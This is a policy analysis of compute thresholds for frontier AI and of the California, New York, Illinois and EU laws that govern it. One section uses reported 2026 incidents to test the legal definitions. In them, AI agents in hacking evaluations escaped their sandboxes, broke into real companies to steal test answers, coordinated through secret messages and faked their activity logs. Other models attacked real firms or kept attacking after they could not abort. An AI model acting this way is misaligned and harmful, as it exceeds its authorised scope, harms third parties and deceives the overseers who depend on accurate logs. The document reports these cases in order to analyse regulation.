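Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10²⁵, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two are above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 (an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶). Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative, and the true figure may be below 10²⁶. Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are below 10²⁵ but can't rule out that they reached it.

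Two groups have tried to project these counts forward. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), written during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives these estimates for the end of 2028:

- 165 models above 10²⁵, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306
- 81 models above 10²⁶, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its slower scenario gave about 10 models and its faster one about 80. The count included only well-known models and treated all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

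All of these figures are uncertain because outsiders mostly have to estimate them. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute. Where Epoch AI has no details of the training run, it often infers compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI puts at 1.6 × 10²⁵, could easily be above or below the EU's threshold.

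In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either companies have since trained larger models without disclosing the figures, or they have used their compute for other things. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that the big companies have spent heavily on experiments to find better training methods. A regulator with the power to demand companies' records could settle the question, which is a fair argument for granting that power.

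Some people in Brussels are alarmed by the growing number of models. According to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they doubted that the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep the number that low. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

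But a count of models overstates the work for a regulator that deals mainly with companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only a dozen developers, which is still within the drafters' range. They include some that few people would call frontier labs, such as the oil company Saudi Aramco.

### Capable models that used less compute

*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the 10²⁶ threshold arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that no research shows models above it are especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and they note that most supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 defended the threshold only as a rough proxy. They don't object to using proxies in general, but they argue that this one is getting worse.

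One reason is algorithmic efficiency. Developers keep finding better data, training methods and model designs, so they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in one year would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ two years later, and the American laws would not cover a model that reached it with that amount. Because of this effect, Epoch AI declined to infer the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from test scores, since a newer model is likely to have used less compute than its scores suggest. More training also does not always make a model markedly better. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model.

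Distillation is a more direct way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. If a 30-billion-parameter model were trained on 10 trillion tokens from the trillion-parameter model described above, its own training would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of even the EU's threshold.

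OpenAI's small "mini" models show that this is a practical problem, however they were made. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks training the mini models probably took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If so, no law in the table covered a model that equaled one of the world's best at writing software, a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

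### Compute spent after training

When lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds, developers used roughly 99% of a model's training compute for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The rest went to post-training, which shapes how the model behaves and reasons. By 2025, industry observers put post-training at 10% to 20% of the total, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that improvements in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This shift need not weaken a threshold if the law counts post-training compute too.

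Compute used to run a model after training is harder to deal with. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more time. Other leading developers soon copied the approach. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the benefit to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. He was describing his own company's product, but even a far smaller gain would matter, because no measure of training compute includes it. A training threshold also doesn't distinguish between one small model working alone and several hundred copies working together on the same task.

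Cost limits the danger somewhat. If a small model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of extra computation, someone has to pay for that computation each time, so the model is mainly dangerous in the hands of people who can afford it. This protection weakens quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that the price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

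### What goes into the total

Lawmakers who choose training compute as the measure still have to define what counts toward it. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and "any subsequent substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which describes the bill as of July 2026. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another fine-tunes it (trains the finished model further) with 2 × 10²⁵ more. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, is above the threshold, although neither company reached it alone. Whether the result counts as a frontier model depends on whether the fine-tuning was "substantial", and the bill would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to write the criteria.

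Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a definition would have to settle:

- If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, does the compute spent on writing the data count?
- If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model goes on learning after release, does all its use count as training?
- If a covered model invents a more efficient design, is a new model built on that design covered as well, however little compute it needed?

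They accept that lawmakers can answer all of these questions. But they worry that each has several plausible answers and that states will choose different ones, so the same model would be covered in one state and exempt in another. A developer with a model near the threshold would also have a reason to count compute in whatever way kept the model below it.

Most of these problems matter only for models near the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations is covered regardless of how failed runs are counted, and companies whose training runs grow fivefold a year soon move well past a fixed threshold. The exception is the question about inherited designs, which could involve very capable models with compute totals far below any threshold. That question is also becoming less hypothetical as AI does more of the research.

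### Repairing a compute threshold

Thresholds are usually defended as only a first filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* says compute may be most useful as an initial metric for identifying models that need closer evaluation. On this view, covering some harmless models does little harm, since the evaluation will clear them. This answers the objection that thresholds cover too many models, but a capable model below the threshold would still never be evaluated.

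Another answer is to let officials change the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and recommend that policymakers be able to change both the metric and the figure. Existing laws and bills mostly do less. California's law provides for recommendations on updating its definitions, and New York's gives officials power to make rules. The FRONTIER Act would let the new Commerce official raise the compute threshold by rule, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising the threshold could exempt models that had become ordinary, but it could not extend coverage to efficient new ones.

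Regulators who have the power to change a threshold may still leave it unchanged. The European Commission listed a review of the EU's threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had still not committed to one. Its hesitation is understandable, because frequent changes to the threshold would make it hard for companies to plan.

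Lawmakers can also combine a compute threshold with other tests. A late amendment to SB 1047 required a covered model to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost at least $100 million in computing. The amendment addressed a weakness of using a compute threshold alone, which would gradually cover smaller companies as compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $45 million in two years. The cost test keeps smaller companies out, but it narrows the law's coverage and doesn't address small models with dangerous abilities.

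The European Commission can widen coverage by designating a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than training compute, and its guidance says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, propose counting how many people use a model. This is a sensible measure of influence on society but a poor guide to weapons risk, where a single user may be enough to cause harm.

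Ball and Ramakrishnan see two problems with a law that decides which models to cover by their dangerous abilities. Such abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. And if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold at least avoids the second problem, because it applies whether or not the developer looks for dangerous abilities.

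### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly base coverage on the company rather than the model. Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, includes sample legal text that covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that a legislature could count only compute spending.

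They compare this to the regulation of banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because a pill does not usually become riskier through anything the manufacturer does after it is made. A bank's products can quickly become dangerous if the bank is badly run, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. AI developers seem to them more like banks. Someone could steal an unpublished training method, an employee could sabotage the safety systems, or a company could use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Rules that apply to one model at a time handle these risks poorly.

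A company-based rule also avoids most of the counting problems. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model is a new one, because the company would report regularly on everything it was training or running. The mini models would be covered because OpenAI made them. Legislators would also find it easier to track which companies spend the most than to follow changes in training methods, and a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

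The obvious way to evade such a rule is to split the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that so few firms are involved that a sham would be easy to spot. They seem right about deliberate evasion, but their sample definition leaves more room for honest disagreement. It covers work whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad abilities comparable to or beyond typical human cognition, and a large technology company could argue for years about which engineers' salaries count.

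A more serious gap is that a company spending $900 million a year is exempt whatever it builds, and efficiency gains and distillation let companies build more for less. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach might not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think the leading companies would need special oversight even then. To guard against everyone else's models, they suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack, but they admit they have no very good answer to how the law should treat those models.

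American lawmakers have so far combined the two methods. California's law and the FRONTIER Act use training compute to decide who is a frontier developer, and apply their heavier duties only to companies above set levels of revenue or, in the federal bill, revenue and spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested something similar as an intermediate step, with a compute threshold triggering rules that then apply to the whole company. Under such a law, a developer that has trained one very large model also has duties for its small ones, to the extent that the rules cover the company's other work. A company that has only ever trained small models is not covered, even if one of them can do what a frontier model could do a year earlier.

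## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: published safety plans and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report certain dangerous events to the state. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. None of the three laws requires developers to ask permission before releasing a model.

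### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was more demanding. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a way of shutting their models down. Developers would also have had to submit compliance statements and incident reports to the state's attorney general, according to a digest of the bill on LegiPlex. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it in September 2024.

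Newsom then convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. In July 2025 Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to put these recommendations into law, announcing the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill that September. The new bill had no audit or shutdown requirement. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analyzing an earlier version, called its approach "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for companies' safety plans.

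### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must address ten subjects, including the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what the developer does when a model reaches them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The developer decides what to promise, so a framework that promised very little could still satisfy the law. The developer must review the framework every year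 and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company may therefore weaken its plan if it publicly explains why. This matters because, as KQED reported, the Future of Life Institute recently warned that many frontier companies are quietly walking back safety commitments.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

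- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, if at all. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

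Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The standard report has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or describe a remedy.

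The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

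*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final text supports part of that complaint. An engineer outside the safety team can still report violations under California's general whistleblower statute, but SB 53 does not protect that engineer for reporting a serious danger that breaks no rule. It also does not protect covered employees who go to a journalist.

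A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to report incidents but faces no fine under the act for failing to.

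On paper, SB 53 answers most of the seven questions with names, dates and amounts. It is weakest on who checks compliance and who has the staff and money to do it. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the act gives it no power to demand a company's records and no budget for the work.

### The first year

The number of incidents that companies reported to California in 2026 is not yet public. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the state's first annual summary, with anonymized totals, is not due until January 1, 2027.

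In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California is still deciding how the law will work in this early period. They describe the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The remaining choices they list include which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be, and how officials should triage information about incidents. The statute gives figures for which companies it covers, but a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

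Singer, who contributed to the study, also helped write the report SB 53 is based on. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study now works at OpenAI. The contributors are well placed to explain the law's purpose, but less detached than an outside auditor would be about whether it works. They accept that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

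At a hearing on August 10, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. That might reflect poor compliance or only a lack of information about compliance, and the legislature had no ready way to tell which.

The clearest public dispute was over whether OpenAI had followed its own published plan. In February, critics alleged that it had released a model without doing so, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode said OpenAI seemed to be answering that its criteria were ambiguous. Whether or not the allegation is correct, that answer points to a weakness in the law's design, because fining companies for breaking their own plans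 gives them a reason to write plans that are hard to break.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, but into a different matter: the OpenAI break-in that became public in July.

### Did the 2026 break-ins have to be reported?

The break-ins, in which models attacked real companies during security tests, are the best available case for checking the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Their details are public.

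OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed and with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. A later outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to Mission Local, agents had also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

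Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth in a September assessment. In each case, the prompt told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.
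- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

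If every model involved took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, an event is reportable when it meets any one of the definition's four clauses.

| Clause | Harm needed | Anthropic's break-ins | OpenAI's break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No | No |
| 2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | No |
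| 3. Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No | No |
| 4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not | Arguable |

The first and third clauses require death or bodily injury, and none has been reported. Losing control of a model is not enough to meet the third clause, even though an ordinary reader would probably say that OpenAI lost control of its agents.

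Property damage can meet the second clause even if no person is harmed. The break-ins match one of the listed kinds of conduct, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the known damage, which includes stolen credentials and several hundred exposed database rows, is far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that a small harm from a catastrophic kind of risk is enough, but Arnold and Llerena read the clause as requiring the full amount, which seems the more natural reading.

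The remaining clause, the fourth, requires no harm, but all of its conditions must hold. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's cases seem to fail the first condition, because the company found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and deceiving a public software registry is not deceiving the developer. The Mythos 5 case is slightly less clear. When Anthropic later tested a new monitoring system on the transcript, the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings also weakly suggested that some of those statements did not match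 its internal state. This looks more like self-serving reasoning than a plan to fool anyone, but that conclusion rests on Anthropic's own reading of its transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

For OpenAI, the first two conditions now look likely to be met. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but faked logs that came to light in late August suggest that some had. The evaluation exception probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The last condition is harder to establish, because it requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that a break-in with little financial damage and no injuries showed one. Someone could argue in response that hundreds of agents jointly attacking a real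 company and falsifying records of it is about as strong a warning as one could get before a catastrophe.

At the August 10 hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before the evidence about faked logs became public, so his answer may not be final on the fourth clause. But under the state's interpretation of its law, no report was due in any of these cases.

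The example also shows a problem with California's 15-day deadline. The clock starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for a developer that doesn't look through its records. Anthropic identified its first three cases on July 24. Had they qualified, the deadline would have been August 8, and the company published its account well before then. But the Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed it.

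### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it. One of her objections was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act close to California's law.

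New York, however, kept a shorter deadline: developers have 72 hours to report incidents, including those they reasonably believe have occurred but have not confirmed, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, and gives that department broad power to make rules. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

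Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains. This fills a gap in the California model, which requires no outside inspection. But the Illinois law doesn't require the framework to be good, so a company could pass the audit by keeping very modest commitments.

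| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
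| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes, with stronger internal channels |

The Illinois penalties and starting dates come from the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the stronger internal channels from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The 72-hour deadline for reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general comes from the news aggregator Particle News, which summarized the bill before Pritzker signed it.

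A shorter deadline would not have required anyone to report the break-ins. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so an event outside California's definition is also outside the other two. Congress may still override all three laws.

### Why incident reporting might be worth having

Companies know far more about their models than governments do, and they have reasons to keep embarrassing events to themselves. Before SB 53 took effect, only three of 13 AI companies in a Stanford group's study regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). The companies' average transparency score from the group had also fallen over the previous year.

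Aviation is the usual model for a mature reporting system. In the United States, an aircraft operator must immediately notify federal accident investigators of certain serious events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if the plane lands safely. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. Investigators can therefore study many small failures without waiting for a crash. In the state AI laws, three of the four clauses apply only after harm has occurred.

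The comparison with aviation has limits. Aircraft of one type stay in service for decades, so finding a fault in one helps in checking the others, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Aviation also has professional investigators who can examine the wreckage.

There is less evidence from AI itself, but it is encouraging, because one company's disclosure has already led another to discover similar failures, as a reporting system is supposed to do. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 test runs two days later, and Anthropic found three break-ins it had not known about. By the end of July it had reached two victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

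OpenAI and Anthropic both published voluntarily, but that is a weak reason not to require disclosure, because companies can leave incidents out and decide how much to reveal. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local notes that the incident was previously undisclosed and that SB 53 didn't cover it either. OpenAI also limited METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated its break-in, to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

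### Three objections, and a defense of narrowness

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the scope of incident reporting is too narrow. If companies report only mass deaths or enormous damage, the state learns little that it would not have learned from the news. They would add events that are unexpected, indicate advanced biological or hacking abilities, or reveal a security failure. They would also require companies to report stolen weights or loss of control before anyone is hurt. They argue that a finding such as deception should be enough to trigger a report but never required for one, because establishing deception often takes the investigation that the report is meant to start.

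A narrow rule has some merit. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks and leaving companies room to experiment. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An office with few specialists could easily be overwhelmed by trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require only a brief notice, or an entry in a periodic report, for many events, and keep urgent deadlines and detailed questions for the worst ones. That seems workable, although someone would still have to sort the notices. The federal FRONTIER Act would similarly have developers report near misses.

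Another difficulty is that the developer decides whether an event qualifies for reporting. Under SB 53, the state has little beyond whistleblowers, reports from the public and the attorney general to check that judgment. The victim can also know about an attack before the developer does. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's own testing, according to KQED. California lets members of the public file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public.

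Companies will write more frankly if their reports are confidential, because competitors and attackers can't read them, and a public description of an unpatched flaw could do harm. But confidentiality also keeps outside experts from examining the reports, and in July it was largely outside experts who worked out which questions to ask OpenAI. SB 53 allows the state to pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but its list of what officials may share doesn't include the summaries about internal use, which are the documents most likely to concern a company's strongest unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena, using Illinois as their example, criticize restrictions of this kind because a state agency with limited authority can do little with such information alone.

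### Changing the definition

Only the legislature can widen SB 53's list of reportable events. The law's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not that of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's, but it can't add to the list. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is only partly true of incident reporting.

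In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations. The recommendations came out on November 18, and his office summarized them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include broader incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state instead of the companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The last two would bring back much of what Newsom vetoed in SB 1047.

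*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarizes two new California laws on auditing. SB 813 lets the state credential independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or an auditor. The November recommendations would make outside oversight mandatory, but they have no legal force until the legislature acts. California bills usually take effect the following January; an urgency clause can bring them into force sooner but needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026).

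## The EU AI Act's rules for the largest models

The EU AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that offer the largest AI models in Europe, wherever they are headquartered. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models and fine them. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. California's officials can read the incident reports that developers send them, but SB 53 gives them no power to demand a company's records.

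The act describes the duties in very general words. They appear in Article 55, which SpringLex's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardized methods "reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
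- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The act defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition gives no figures like California's 50 people or $1 billion. Article 55 also doesn't specify how many tests are enough, or how many days a developer has before a delay becomes "undue". A code of practice later supplied most of these details.

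### From four duties to a code

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months. In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) expanded the four duties into ten commitments, each with more specific measures. CSET called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, also apply to smaller general-purpose models.

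Signing the code is voluntary. The text of the act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* lets developers rely on a code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonized standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows neither a code nor a harmonized standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

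The code may become the basis for firmer rules. If the standards bodies don't produce the standards, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", according to the marked-up act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that did not follow them would have to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

### From notification to release

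A developer planning the training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations worked out earlier must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will, which usually happens before training ends. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. In the earlier fine-tuning example, the second company added about 22% of the original compute, so it would not take on those duties. The FRONTIER Act would leave a future official to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.

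A developer that has signed the code must then complete a safety framework within four weeks of its notification and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives the full text. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the code requires less public disclosure than California's law.

Every signatory must then assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; help with cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks that its model might pose. Qualified outside evaluators must take part in the testing unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched for evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is understandable in a field with few auditors, but the AI Office will have to check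 how hard companies search.

The developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to keep out, which must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists some of the resulting protections, such as preventing unauthorized network access and guarding unreleased weights. A model is exempt if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

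Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model's characteristics, its risks and the precautions taken. In it, the developer has to justify the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that claim would no longer hold. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models and keeps the underlying documents for at least ten years.

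The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the code is not a licensing scheme. A developer can file its report and release the model on the same day, and if the AI Office disagrees, it has to act after the release.

### The developer defines acceptable risk

The code makes each developer divide every systemic risk into measurable tiers, but neither the code nor the act specifies how much risk is too much. The tiers are defined mainly by what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model has reached. The developer has to explain which precautions it would need at each tier, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

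In a hypothetical case, a developer might place a model in the second tier for biological weapons if novices using it complete twice as many steps of a harmless practice task as novices without it. If a test showed that a model had reached that tier and the matching precautions were not in place, the developer could not treat the risk as acceptable. It would have to add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict, delay or withdraw it.

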